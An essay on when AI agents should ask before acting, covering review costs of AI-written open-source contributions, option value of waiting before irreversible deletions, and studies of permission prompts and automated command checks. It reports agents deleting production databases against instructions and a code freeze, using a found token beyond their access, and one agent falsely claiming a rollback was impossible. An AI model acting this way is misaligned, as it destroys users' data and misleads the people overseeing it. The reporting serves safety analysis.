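In the decision rule, *H* includes the time a recipient spends on unwanted work, so it is above zero even when nothing breaks. Time spent reviewing wanted work cancels out, as the benefit *B* does, because the recipient has to review that work whether or not the helper asked first.

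The case for asking therefore depends on how long it takes to find out that work is unwanted. A user who didn't want the folder tidied can tell at a glance, but somebody may have to read most of a software change before realising that it solves the wrong problem. Suppose that takes an hour, while a question takes five minutes to read and answer. Even if the change took no effort to produce and did no other harm, the helper should ask first unless more than 91.7% sure that the recipient wants it. If the change takes only a minute to read, a five-minute question is never worthwhile. This fits React's different rules for bug fixes and larger changes.

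### Cheap contributions to open-source software

Open-source software is a good test of whether review gets easier when production does, because contributions, which outsiders usually make through pull requests, became easy to produce within a few years. In February 2026, GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* described the change this way: "The cost to create has dropped but the cost to review has not."

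Bad code no longer looks bad, so reviewers who could once reject careless work on sight now have to read it or run it. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026), a study of the rules on AI contributions in 67 open-source projects, quotes the maintainers of Metasploit, a security-testing tool, on submissions that were "well-formatted, looked really neat, and did nothing it said it did". *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

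The problem was worse for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, which paid rewards to people who found security flaws. According to the analyst firm RedMonk, about 20% of the reports by mid-2025 were "AI slop", meaning unchecked, low-quality AI output, and only 5% of that year's reports identified real vulnerabilities. In January 2026, curl's lead developer ended the rewards after seven reports in sixteen hours had revealed no vulnerabilities. GitHub says that each AI-generated report took hours to check. If each report took two hours, reviewers would spend 40 hours checking reports for every real vulnerability at that 5% rate.

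Relief workers have a similar problem when people send unrequested goods to a disaster area. A family can clear out its wardrobe in half an hour, but somebody then has to unload, sort and store the clothes, and perhaps throw them away. If that takes ten minutes a box, 1,000 boxes take about 167 hours, even if nobody needs the clothes. A relief organisation can publish a list of what it needs so that donors don't each have to ask. A software project can do the same with a list of accepted issues.

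### Stricter rules for outsiders

In January 2026, Ghostty, a program for typing commands to a computer, began allowing outsiders to submit AI-written code only for issues that its maintainers had already accepted. CodeNote's *How OSS Contribution Policies Changed in Response to AI Slop* reports the reason given at the time: the effort of contributing used to filter contributions, and AI agents had removed that effort. The number of bad pull requests had risen roughly tenfold or more.

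Ghostty's maintainers use AI heavily themselves, and a later version of the project's *AI POLICY* exempts them from its rules because they have shown good judgement. The requirement to ask first also applies to contributions made without AI. The project's general guidelines say that any pull request should implement an accepted issue, and Ghostty warns that undiscussed ones may be closed or left waiting indefinitely.

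OpenAI tightened its rules for outside contributions to Codex, its coding agent, in two steps. An early version of OpenAI's *Contributing* told anyone who wanted to add a feature to get approval "before spending time building it". OpenAI (2026) announced in January that the Codex team would close uninvited pull requests without review, because accepting outside bug fixes "did not scale well". A later version of OpenAI's *Contributing* refuses all outside code, invited or not. It explains that reviewing and reworking an outsider's change can take longer than writing the fix, and that writing code is comparatively easy with Codex's help. The team still welcomes bug reports and analyses of what causes a bug.

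The first version of the Codex rule protected the contributor's time, while later versions protect the team's. The rule became stricter as contributing took less effort, although steps 3 and 4 of the argument suggest it should have become looser.

The Codex rule also shows that a helper's labour is worth less to recipients who can easily get the work done themselves, so *B* falls along with *e*. The argument doesn't account for this fall in *B*. Steve Ruiz, the founder of the drawing tool tldraw, now closes all outside pull requests automatically. RedMonk quotes him asking why he would want someone else to write the code if that is the easy part. When *B* is this low, the decision rule may imply neither asking nor acting, and the helper may be most useful by reporting the problem.

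Most of the projects that Yang and colleagues studied didn't go as far as OpenAI. Forty of the 67 mainly allow AI contributions under special conditions, such as disclosing the AI use and having a person take responsibility for the result. Fourteen mainly reject them, and 13 rely on their ordinary quality standards. Several require agreement in advance. PyTorch, a machine-learning library, accepts only pull requests linked to an issue that is ready for work. The maintainers of Docusaurus, a tool for building documentation websites, complain of thousand-line AI submissions that add features nobody requested.

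Yang and colleagues describe a general shift from reviewing finished code to controlling what people may submit. They selected large, well-known projects that already had rules about AI, so their counts don't show how common such rules are. They also didn't measure whether the rules work.

### Effort as a filter

The rules may have become stricter because contributions became easier to write. When a substantial change took days to write, few people wrote one unless they cared about the project. Andreas Kling, the founder of the web browser Ladybird, gave this explanation when he stopped accepting public pull requests in June 2026. *From Policy Documents to Closing the Gate* (Shigeoka, 2026) quotes him as saying that effort used to be "a reasonable proxy for good faith". On this view, a written ask-first rule replaces the filter that effort used to provide.

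To see how the filter works, suppose 20 people care enough about a project to spend two days on a change, and another 200 would contribute only if it took five minutes. Reviewing a change takes an hour, and reading a proposal takes five minutes. If contributors must propose changes first, the maintainers receive 220 proposals and approve 40.

| | Two days of work per change | Five minutes of work per change | Five minutes of work, proposal first |
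|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to review | 20 | 220 | 40 |
| Useful changes | 15 | 25 | 25 |
| Maintainers' time | 20 hours | 220 hours | 58 hours |
| Time per useful change | 1.3 hours | 8.8 hours | 2.3 hours |

The ask-first rule saves most of the extra review time, but maintainers spend 18 of the 58 hours reading proposals. An agent can write a proposal as easily as it writes code, so enough proposals could overwhelm the maintainers too.

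Some projects have therefore deliberately made contributing take a little more effort. According to CodeNote, Ghostty has since February 2026 required first-time contributors to introduce themselves in a request written in their own words, not by AI. The maintainers of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, banned AI-written issues and discussions that month, and in March limited new contributors to one open pull request each.

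Ask-first rules existed before the filter failed, though the filter explanation is still plausible. OpenAI's early rule required approval for new features, citing the contributor's own time. *Pull requests*, another open-source project's guide for contributors, still gives that reason, and adds that its requirements matter more now because of AI slop and malicious attacks. Contributions that take little effort seem to have given maintainers a new reason for the existing rule and a reason to enforce it.

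Other rules address problems that more effort wouldn't solve. QEMU and NetBSD object to AI-generated code because its copyright status remains unclear however carefully someone checks it. Kling also worried about attackers willing to put in a lot of patient effort to earn a project's trust so that they can slip a vulnerability into its code.

In curl's case, the money seems to have mattered too. According to CodeNote, the large number of bad reports visibly fell after curl ended the rewards and moved to a system based on reporters' reputations. False reports were as easy to produce as before, but reporters had less to gain from them. Since curl made both changes, it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

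Effort was also a crude filter. GitHub concedes that it kept people out and didn't guarantee quality, although it selected for people who had engaged with the project. Good work can also take little effort now. The researcher Joshua Rogers used AI tools to produce a long list of possible problems in curl, and RedMonk reports that the list led to fixes for fifty real bugs.

Maintainers can also save time by not reviewing. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most pull requests people wrote with AI were closed without any explicit review. Those from contributors who owned none of the code were approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. In such projects, contributions that are easy to produce may take little of anyone's time, but their mistakes may also go unnoticed.

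### Automated checks instead of prior approval

Perhaps AI can reduce the work of reviewing too. AutoGPT, an open-source project for building agents, lets agents submit pull requests without prior approval but requires the submissions to pass automated checks. In GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*, the AutoGPT engineer Nicholas Tindle describes unsolicited contributions as "somebody else paying for your compute". When he gave the interview in May 2026, the project had around 150 open pull requests, many written by agents.

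The AutoGPT project warns agents in its instructions that it will close any pull request that doesn't follow its template. The template's test plan section is worded to prompt the agent to run the program and try the change. Contributors must also sign a licence agreement in a web browser, which agents are bad at, so a person has to get involved. If nobody signs within a week, the project closes the request.

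Tindle says that AutoGPT now almost never gets pull requests that don't work, but instead gets ones that work but don't fit the project's plans. Asking first would have prevented that problem. However, a contributor can get approval for a good idea and then submit code that doesn't run, so asking first and submitting working code complement each other.

AutoGPT's most thorough automated test uses eight agents for each pull request and is so expensive that the project runs it only on very small or very large ones. Whoever merges a change also has to maintain it, and Tindle considers that a legitimate reason to close a working pull request.

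AI reviewers can also give developers more to review. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, but 89% checked whether AI review comments were valid. The results don't support the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of handling so many changes. But they are only correlations, and developers may turn to AI review because they already have too much to read.

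### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to review when code takes less effort to produce. It followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company didn't cap spending on AI tools.

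| Measure | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The average developer submitted 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The company's total grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle, and the pull requests were longer. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. The company kept up by using AI reviewers and, towards the end, automatic approval for some changes. Limited human review capacity therefore restricted how much code people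 examined, but it didn't stop the company from shipping far more.

The study found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, although it fell by six percentage points. If the two merge rates apply to the same months as the output figures, unmerged pull requests rose from about two per developer per month to nearly seven, though some may have been waiting for a decision. Neither the merge rate nor the share of pull requests undoing earlier changes shows that less human review is harmless, since lenient reviewers merge more and developers don't undo a change because of a defect they haven't noticed.

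AI-labelled pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month. They didn't need more rounds of review, though AI-generated code did in the analysis that *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites. The delay isn't necessarily due to AI, because the company applied the labels itself and AI may have written the more complicated changes.

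The share of the extra output caused by AI is also uncertain, because developers chose when and how heavily to use it. The more cautious main estimate from He and colleagues is a 1.46-fold increase rather than a doubling, and they regard the company as an unusually favourable case. Human review also hasn't fallen everywhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations and found that the review rate for pull requests without detectable AI use stayed at about 80%. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower, but weighting the analysis by contributor removed this gap, which suggests that a few prolific people accounted for it.

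The company study doesn't test whether developers should ask before they start. The developers all worked for the same business, so most of their changes were presumably wanted, and the company still merged 85% of them. Asking first keeps reviewers from having to check unwanted work, but it can't do much about a shortage of reviewers when most of the work is wanted and still needs checking.

### Strangers and a user's own agent

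Most of the open-source rules are for strangers, who know little about a project's plans and may be after a reward or credit. A user's own agent usually has a better idea of what the user wants, because the user gave it the task and can correct it. Suppose again that unwanted work takes an hour to recognise and a question takes five minutes. If there is a 30% chance that the recipient wants a stranger's change, asking prevents an average of 42 minutes of wasted review. If the user's own agent is 95% sure that the user wants a change, asking prevents an average of only three minutes, which is less than the question takes, so the agent should go ahead.

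A user with many agents can still be in the same position as a maintainer. If ten agents each deliver a result that takes an hour to check, the user can't check them all in an eight-hour day, even if every result is wanted. The agents need to make their work easier to review. In the shared folder, checking 400 individually chosen names at six seconds each would take 40 minutes. If the agent instead names every file by date, client and subject, the user can approve the rule, look at ten examples and finish in a couple of minutes. Some names may still be wrong, but they are easy to correct.

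It also matters when the user has to spend this time. If they need the report by noon, any time they spend on the renamed files leaves less for checking the report. An agent that mentions the clutter in a closing line lets the user deal with it later, when they have less urgent things to do.

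## Actions that cannot be undone

Somebody can rename a badly named file in seconds, but recreating a deleted one can take hours. The decision rule therefore favours asking before deletion, even when an agent's labour costs nothing.

### What it takes to restore the earlier state

An action counts as irreversible if undoing it is impossible or takes far more work than doing it. The difference can grow as agents get faster. For example, an agent that deletes 400 files in three seconds may leave colleagues with 50 hours of rewriting.

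Data with a copy elsewhere is the easiest to restore. If the 400 files are also in last night's backup, the loss is the time it takes to notice they are gone and copy them back, plus any changes made since the backup.

Lost data that has no copy may be impossible to recover, though people can sometimes rebuild part of it from other records, such as a budget from bank statements. The rebuilt version is rarely identical. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, describes similar degrees of reversibility in nature. Farmland that used to be primary forest can become forest again and may look much like the original forest, but its ecology will be different.

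Other effects happen outside the system that holds the data, so restoring a backup doesn't reverse them. If the helper emails the 400 files to a client by mistake, the user still has every file but can't make the client forget what was in them. Changing a leaked password stops people from using it again but doesn't reverse what they have already done with it. If a manager has signed a contract because of a wrong figure in a spreadsheet, correcting the spreadsheet doesn't cancel the contract.

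### Why waiting can be worth something

Economists studied irreversible decisions long before AI agents, mostly in connection with land. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, working separately, considered whether an owner should develop a piece of land or preserve it. A conventional analysis compares the expected benefits of the two. This undervalues preservation if development is irreversible and better information is coming, because an owner who preserves the land now can still develop it after learning more.

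Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with two periods. Let *X* be the later benefit if the land is under development and *Y* the later benefit if it is still wild. Both are uncertain today. An owner who waits will learn *X* and *Y* and then choose the larger, which is worth E[max(*X*, *Y*)] on average. An owner who has to settle the later plan today can only choose whichever has the larger expected value. The difference is the option value of waiting:

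E[max(*X*, *Y*)] − max(E[*X*], E[*Y*])

This value is never negative, because choosing after learning the facts can't be worse on average than choosing before. It doesn't depend on the owner disliking risk. Fisher describes it as the value of information to an owner who hasn't yet acted. An owner who has already cleared the forest may still learn what it was worth, but can no longer use the information.

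Waiting has this value only if the owner will learn something in the meantime, as the OECD chapter points out. Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. In the chapter's example of global warming, postponing action avoids spending money that could not be recovered later, but lets the damage grow. Similarly, while an agent waits for permission to shut out an intruder, the intruder can keep copying a company's files.

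The result is most reliable for all-or-nothing choices like these. When people can take part of an action, for instance by developing a tenth of the land, irreversibility doesn't always favour holding back.

### Deleting the files today or tomorrow

Suppose an agent is about to delete the 400 files permanently, and the user is away until tomorrow. There is a 10% chance the user will say that somebody needs the files. As before, deleting unneeded files saves 300 minutes of searching, and recreating needed ones takes 3,000. Waiting a day reduces the saving to 295 minutes, because people search a cluttered folder for one more day.

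Delete today: 0.9 × 300 − 0.1 × 3,000 = −30

Wait, then follow the answer: 0.9 × 295 + 0.1 × 0 = 265.5

Keep the files for good: 0

The option value is 265.5 minutes. If no answer could come, the agent's best plan for tomorrow would be to keep the files, which has a value of zero, because deleting them tomorrow would lose 34.5 minutes on average.

Option value can also change a decision that looks safe. If there is only a 5% chance that somebody needs the files, deleting them today is worth 135 minutes on average, which is better than keeping them for good. But waiting a day for the answer is worth about 280 minutes. The agent should delete the files immediately only if the chance that somebody needs them is below about 0.17%.

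Waiting for an answer is close to asking in the decision rule. But information can also arrive without a question, so a helper with nobody to ask can still wait and watch for it. For example, a colleague may come back from holiday and open one of the files, or the folder's access history may show after a month that nobody has used them.

A backup makes a wrong deletion less harmful, which can reverse the result. The table uses the original 10% chance and assumes restoring the files from a copy takes 30 minutes.

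| Safeguard | Average loss if somebody needs the files | Value of deleting today | Value of waiting a day | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | −30 | 265.5 | Wait |
| A backup that always works | 30 | 267 | 265.5 | Delete today |
| A backup that fails one time in 20 | 178.5 | 252 | 265.5 | Wait |
| A 30-day Trash folder, when people notice half of such losses too late | 1,515 | 118.5 | 265.5 | Wait |

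With a perfect backup, deleting today is better than waiting by only a minute and a half. If the backup fails more than about once in 200 attempts, waiting is better. The Trash folder protects a file only until it is emptied. That is long enough for somebody to notice that a file they open every week is missing, but not long enough for a file the accountant needs every April.

### Three deleted databases

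In three incidents, AI agents deleted databases that companies were using. Most of the public information comes from the databases' owners, but in two cases the company that ran the platform confirmed the main facts.

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by its founder, Crane, describes how an AI agent deleted the company's production database on 24 April 2026. The agent, Cursor running the model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, which is separate and used for testing. It ran into credentials that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds, and the volume turned out to hold both the live database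 that customers depended on and the volume's own backups.

Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees that nobody had told the agent to delete a database and that Railway's API carried out the agent's command at once.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether the token could have been restricted. Crane had created it to add and remove web addresses, and says Railway neither warned that it could also delete data nor offered a way to restrict it. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process of creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because the narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists limit an agent to one workspace, or to one project and environment, whereas Crane also wanted to limit the kinds of operation.

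The agent had an instruction that more or less required it to ask first. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent quoted a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requests them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, so the wording didn't strictly cover deleting a volume, though the rule's purpose obviously did. The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and that it should have asked first. This explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted, although Crane treats it as a confession. A language model can write a plausible explanation afterwards whether or not it is true.

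At first, the newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. He spent the Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway also had disaster backups at another site, and on 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back*, 2026). Abdelwahab says the recovery was complete. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, still says PocketOS recovered its database from the three-month-old backup, but also quotes Railway's statement that it had restored the data.

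The instruction was clearer in the Replit incident of July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was trying out an agent on Replit, a platform for building software by describing it in ordinary language. According to his posts, which Fortune reported that month, the agent deleted a live database covering more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did this during a "code and action freeze", meant to stop all changes to live systems, and despite an explicit instruction not to proceed without human approval.

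Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called the deletion unacceptable. After the deletion, the agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, wouldn't work. He tried one anyway and got the data back. It is less certain why the agent was wrong, but Lemkin suspected that it had either made up its answer or didn't know what recovery options existed. If he had believed it and given up, the data would have been lost permanently.

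The third incident is known almost entirely from Grigorev's own account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* (2026). Grigorev runs online courses through DataTalks.Club. On 26 February 2026 he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a different website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. He managed his AWS systems with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes servers and databases from a written description and records what exists in a "state file". The agent advised him to keep the new site separate from the course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

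The state file was still on Grigorev's old computer, so Terraform found no record of the existing systems and started building duplicates. Grigorev stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. While the agent worked, he copied the old Terraform folder across so the agent could compare the two sets. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the whole course platform. It then said it would run "terraform destroy" because this would be cleaner than removing items one at a time. Grigorev thought that sounded logical and didn't stop it.

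The command deleted the platform, its database of two and a half years of coursework, and the automatic snapshots. AWS support later found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. He had to buy a more expensive support plan to get a quick reply. His account is credible partly because he blames himself for letting the agent run commands that he should have checked.

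### Questions, access and backups

The table sets out whether three safeguards would have prevented or limited each loss.

| Incident | A question to the user | Narrower access | A separate backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Perhaps, if it had identified the volume as the live one | Yes, if the token couldn't delete the live volume | It would have shortened the outage |
| Replit | Yes, but the agent ignored an instruction to get approval | Yes, if the agent couldn't reach the live database | The rollback already restored the data |
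| DataTalks.Club | Probably not, unless it had listed what would disappear | Yes, if the course platform had been in another account | It would have shortened the outage |

A question helps only if the agent understands the action well enough to describe it. If the PocketOS agent believed the volume was for staging, it might have asked, "May I delete this staging volume?" Crane could reasonably have said yes. To ask a useful question, the agent would have had to check what the volume contained, and after checking it would probably have had no reason to delete it.

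Grigorev's case comes close to testing this point, because the agent told him which command it was going to run and why, and he could have objected. If it had formally asked for approval in the same words, he would probably have given it, since both were working from the mistaken assumption that the command would delete only the duplicates. A list of what the command would destroy, including the course database, would have given him a much better chance of catching the mistake. He now reviews every Terraform plan by hand.

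The Replit case is the only one of the three in which asking first would very probably have prevented the damage. Lemkin had declared a freeze, so he was very unlikely to agree to delete the database. But the agent had already been told to get approval, and repeating the instruction might not have worked any better.

Narrower access doesn't rely on the agent understanding or obeying instructions. After the incident, Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones, so that an agent working in development can't damage production data. Grigorev similarly argues in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that access boundaries matter more than trying to block every dangerous command. His most direct change was to stop the agent from executing commands or writing files in his Terraform work, which Chandler overlooks in saying that Grigorev's safeguards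 didn't include any changes to the agent.

The same restriction also makes an agent less useful. Grigorev has to run the commands himself, and an agent that can't delete anything can't clear out duplicates. A boundary works best when it follows a clear line in the work, such as the one between testing and production. Fortune (2026) attributes Grigorev's loss to a set-up mistake that made the software mix up what was real and what was safe to delete. If the two had been in different accounts, the mix-up would have done much less damage.

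### Developers' written guidance

*Claude's Constitution*, written mainly by Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, sets out how Anthropic's models should behave. It generally favours good judgement over strict rules, because rules fail to anticipate every situation. It makes an exception where errors are serious enough that predictability becomes critical, or where individual judgement may not be reliable enough.

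Permanent deletion by an agent that can't tell live storage from test storage meets both conditions, so this reasoning supports a firm rule against deleting without approval, but not against renaming files without approval. Askell and Carlsmith also regard excessive caution as a real downside, and write that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. An agent that stopped for approval before every file operation would also fall short of their aims.

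OpenAI recently advised developers to have agents stop before destructive or irreversible steps, which is closer to a rule. The agent still has to recognise such steps. Asking before every deletion is simpler than asking only before irreversible ones, because the agent doesn't need to know whether a working backup exists, but it produces more unnecessary questions.

Written guidance can fail even when it is clear. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that training is difficult and that Claude may not always behave as they intend. Crane had paid for what he considered the best model available and had given it explicit safety rules. He concludes that instructions are only advice, and that the systems an agent acts on should enforce the limits. He wants destructive commands to require confirmation that the agent can't supply, such as a reply to a text message. That would make asking first a technical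 requirement, although it would still depend on a person reading the message carefully.

### Whether better backups make asking unnecessary

All three owners got their data back, which is a good argument for relying on backups. A backup protects the user even if the agent ignores its instructions, and it uses computing time instead of the user's attention. Agents also make precautions easier to take. An agent can copy 400 apparently useless files in seconds before deleting them, which few human assistants would do.

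Railway mainly responded in this way. Customers who deleted a volume on the company's website already had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, describes the case of another customer, who lost a volume on 13 April. An employee explained that the API command deleted data immediately and permanently. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API. Abdelwahab describes the general approach as making destructive actions slow and recoverable ones fast.

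The objection is largely right for data with a reliable copy that is quick to restore. The incidents show how a copy can fall short. Railway kept volume backups in the volume they were meant to protect, so a single command removed both. Grigorev's automatic snapshots disappeared with his database for a similar reason. Crane's older backup survived but lacked the last three months of bookings.

Grigorev's new arrangements deal with most of these weaknesses. He keeps some backups outside Terraform's control, so a command like the one that destroyed the platform can't delete them. Every night, a program builds a database from the latest backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and runs a simple query to check that it works. It then keeps that database ready in case the live one fails. In the earlier calculation, a backup had to work about 199 times in 200 to justify deleting without asking, and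 an owner who never tests a backup has little basis for that much confidence.

An undo feature also covers only the actions its designers planned for. A delay on deleting volumes doesn't necessarily protect data that someone deletes inside a volume. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad reports running a command that removes a whole section of a database. The first person to reply said that Railway could do nothing unless the customer had made or enabled backups. The customer then cited the disaster backups that had rescued PocketOS and asked for an engineer to look into it.

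Data without a copy is a harder case for the objection. An agent can routinely make a copy before deleting data, which moves the data into the safer group. But a copy can defeat the purpose of the job. If a user wants a former employee's medical records destroyed, an agent that leaves them in a backup hasn't finished. The deletion has to be permanent, so the agent needs to be sure it has the right records before it starts. If it can't establish that from the user's instructions, it should ask.

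Backups don't restore what people lost while the data was missing, either. Crane's customers had renters arriving to collect cars on Saturday morning and no record of who they were. The database was recovered on Monday, too late to help the firms with those renters. A backup that the company could have switched to within minutes would have prevented most of this harm, so better backups help as long as the damage comes from missing data.

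A message sent to the wrong client or a secret posted on a public website can't be taken back. The nearest equivalent of an undo button is a delay before the action takes effect. An email program can hold an outgoing message for an hour, which preserves the option that Arrow and Fisher described, because the user can still send the message or cancel it. But the delay helps only if somebody looks at the message before it goes out. If the user is in a two-hour meeting, holding the email for an hour only postpones the mistake, and the agent would do better to leave it as a draft and ask.

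## What asking costs the user and how well it protects

Leaving an email as a draft protects the user only if the user reads it before sending. Someone who runs ten agents may come out of a meeting to find ten drafts and questions waiting, and go through the last few with little thought. So far, the cost of asking, *k*, in the decision rule has mostly been a fixed number of minutes per question, and the rule has been based on the assumption that asking stops every unwanted action. Both assumptions become doubtful as questions pile up.

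### Several agents and one manager

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a manager whose agents each handle a different purchase. Each agent lacks one fact, such as the longest delivery time the manager would accept. In each short time period, an agent can search old records for the missing fact or do work that doesn't need it, such as calculating shipping costs. It can also send the manager a question and keep searching or working until the answer comes. The manager is available only in some periods and answers at most one question in each.

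Each search has a cost, as does each period in which a purchase is unfinished. Asking the manager a question adds a cost for the interruption and another for the time the manager spends answering. If the agent then finds the fact itself, it can withdraw the question, which saves the answering time but not the interruption.

Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the fact, so at some point the agent should ask. Suppose an agent has no other work left and there is a 60% chance that the records contain the fact. If they do, each search has a 50% chance of finding it. The manager is available half the time. A search costs 0.1, an answer costs 1, and so does each period of delay. The best time to ask then depends on the interruption fee.

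| Interruption fee | Failed searches before asking | Chance that one more search would succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | 0 | 30% |
| 3 | 1 | 21% |
| 8 | 3 | 8% |
| 60 | 6 | 1% |

The fee must roughly double to justify each further search. When the fee is low, the agent asks at once but keeps searching while the manager is busy, until five searches have failed. When the fee is 60, the agent makes a sixth search before asking, because finding the fact would still save the fee.

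In this model, searching counts as helper effort, so cheap AI labour leads to fewer questions. The agent needs the fact as much as before, but can more often find it without asking the manager.

### Why a busy agent may ask sooner

Wang and colleagues prove that having other work to do can give an agent more reason to ask. If an agent still has to calculate shipping costs, it delays that calculation by searching for the answer, whereas the manager can answer a question while the agent calculates.

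In their example, the records have a 50% chance of containing the fact, and a single search settles whether they do. The manager is again available half the time, a search costs 0.1, and each of the other costs is 1. An agent with no other work should search first and ask only if the search fails, so the manager answers half the time. An agent with one period of work left should ask immediately. If the manager is free, the answer arrives while the agent works. Otherwise, the agent searches and withdraws the question if it finds the fact. The manager then answers 75% of the time.

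This depends on the agent being able to withdraw a question. If it had to stop searching once it had asked, it would do better to search first, and its expected total cost would rise slightly, from 3.55 to 3.60. Being able to withdraw questions therefore lowers the total cost but takes more of the manager's time, so asking few questions isn't by itself a sign of a good agent.

### Which question to answer first

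When several agents have questions, each answer keeps the others waiting. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, the manager is always available but can answer only one question per period. Each period of delay costs 4 for purchase A, which is urgent, and 1 for purchase B. One search has a 75% chance of finding the missing fact for A and a 10% chance for B. If these are the only two purchases, the manager should answer A first, but the expected total cost is only slightly lower than if B goes first (6.10 against 6.14).

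If there is also a purchase C, where each period of delay costs 0.5 and only the manager knows the answer, the manager should answer B first (7.36 against 7.65), because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave the manager free for C. Adding C changes the best order without changing A or B, so no score that an agent calculates from its own task alone can always order the questions correctly.

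Wang and colleagues propose a method that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the method's cost was on average 0.07% above the lowest possible. Its cost was 18% lower than that of always asking the most urgent question without searching, 29% lower than that of searching once before asking, and 31% lower than that of asking in random order.

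Most of that saving came from choosing sensibly between searching and asking. A version that ignored the other agents did almost as well. Taking them into account saved only another 1.1%, though it saved 12% with 48 tasks. The manager's availability mattered much more. Always asking cost 6% more than the best policy when the manager was always available, and 60% more when the manager was available a quarter of the time.

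They also tested the method with agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which chose suppliers and sent their questions to a scripted manager. When searching was expensive and the manager was rarely available, the method cost 11% less on average than always asking. That average covers only ten sets of tasks, and the saving varied widely between them. When searching was expensive but the manager was always available, the method also asked every question, so it saved nothing.

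This model assumes that the interruption fee is known. Dong and colleagues, whose agents compare the value of a question with its cost, note that measuring the mental effort of answering is still an open problem. They assign the same cost to every question, from the first to the fifteenth. An agent can ask too much even when it knows the exact cost of a question. In a guessing game with Gemini 2.5 Flash, their method beat every hand-tuned alternative by 1.36 points when a question cost 0.05. When a question cost 0.20, it lost 0.96 points, while an agent that never asked would have scored zero.

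### How often people catch a dangerous command

Coding agents, which can ask the user for permission before running a command, provide the best evidence on whether people read what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, in which the agent describes its work before starting. Most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too, so the 97% doesn't prove that users are careless.

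Better evidence comes from a controlled study in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with the agent. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated check, a language model that reviews commands before they run, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

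The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check did equally well throughout. Requiring both kinds of approval would have added little protection, because the testers refused only six commands that the check allowed, and both allowed another 110.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default in its product. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a database had been deleted. They also knew they were being evaluated, although not for what, which may have made them more careful than usual. Some of the fall from 17% to 5% may reflect who the testers were, since people who click quickly see more prompts.

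Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and a language model judged the harm. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the check is better than constant prompts, but notes that it would still have let 11% of the planted commands through.

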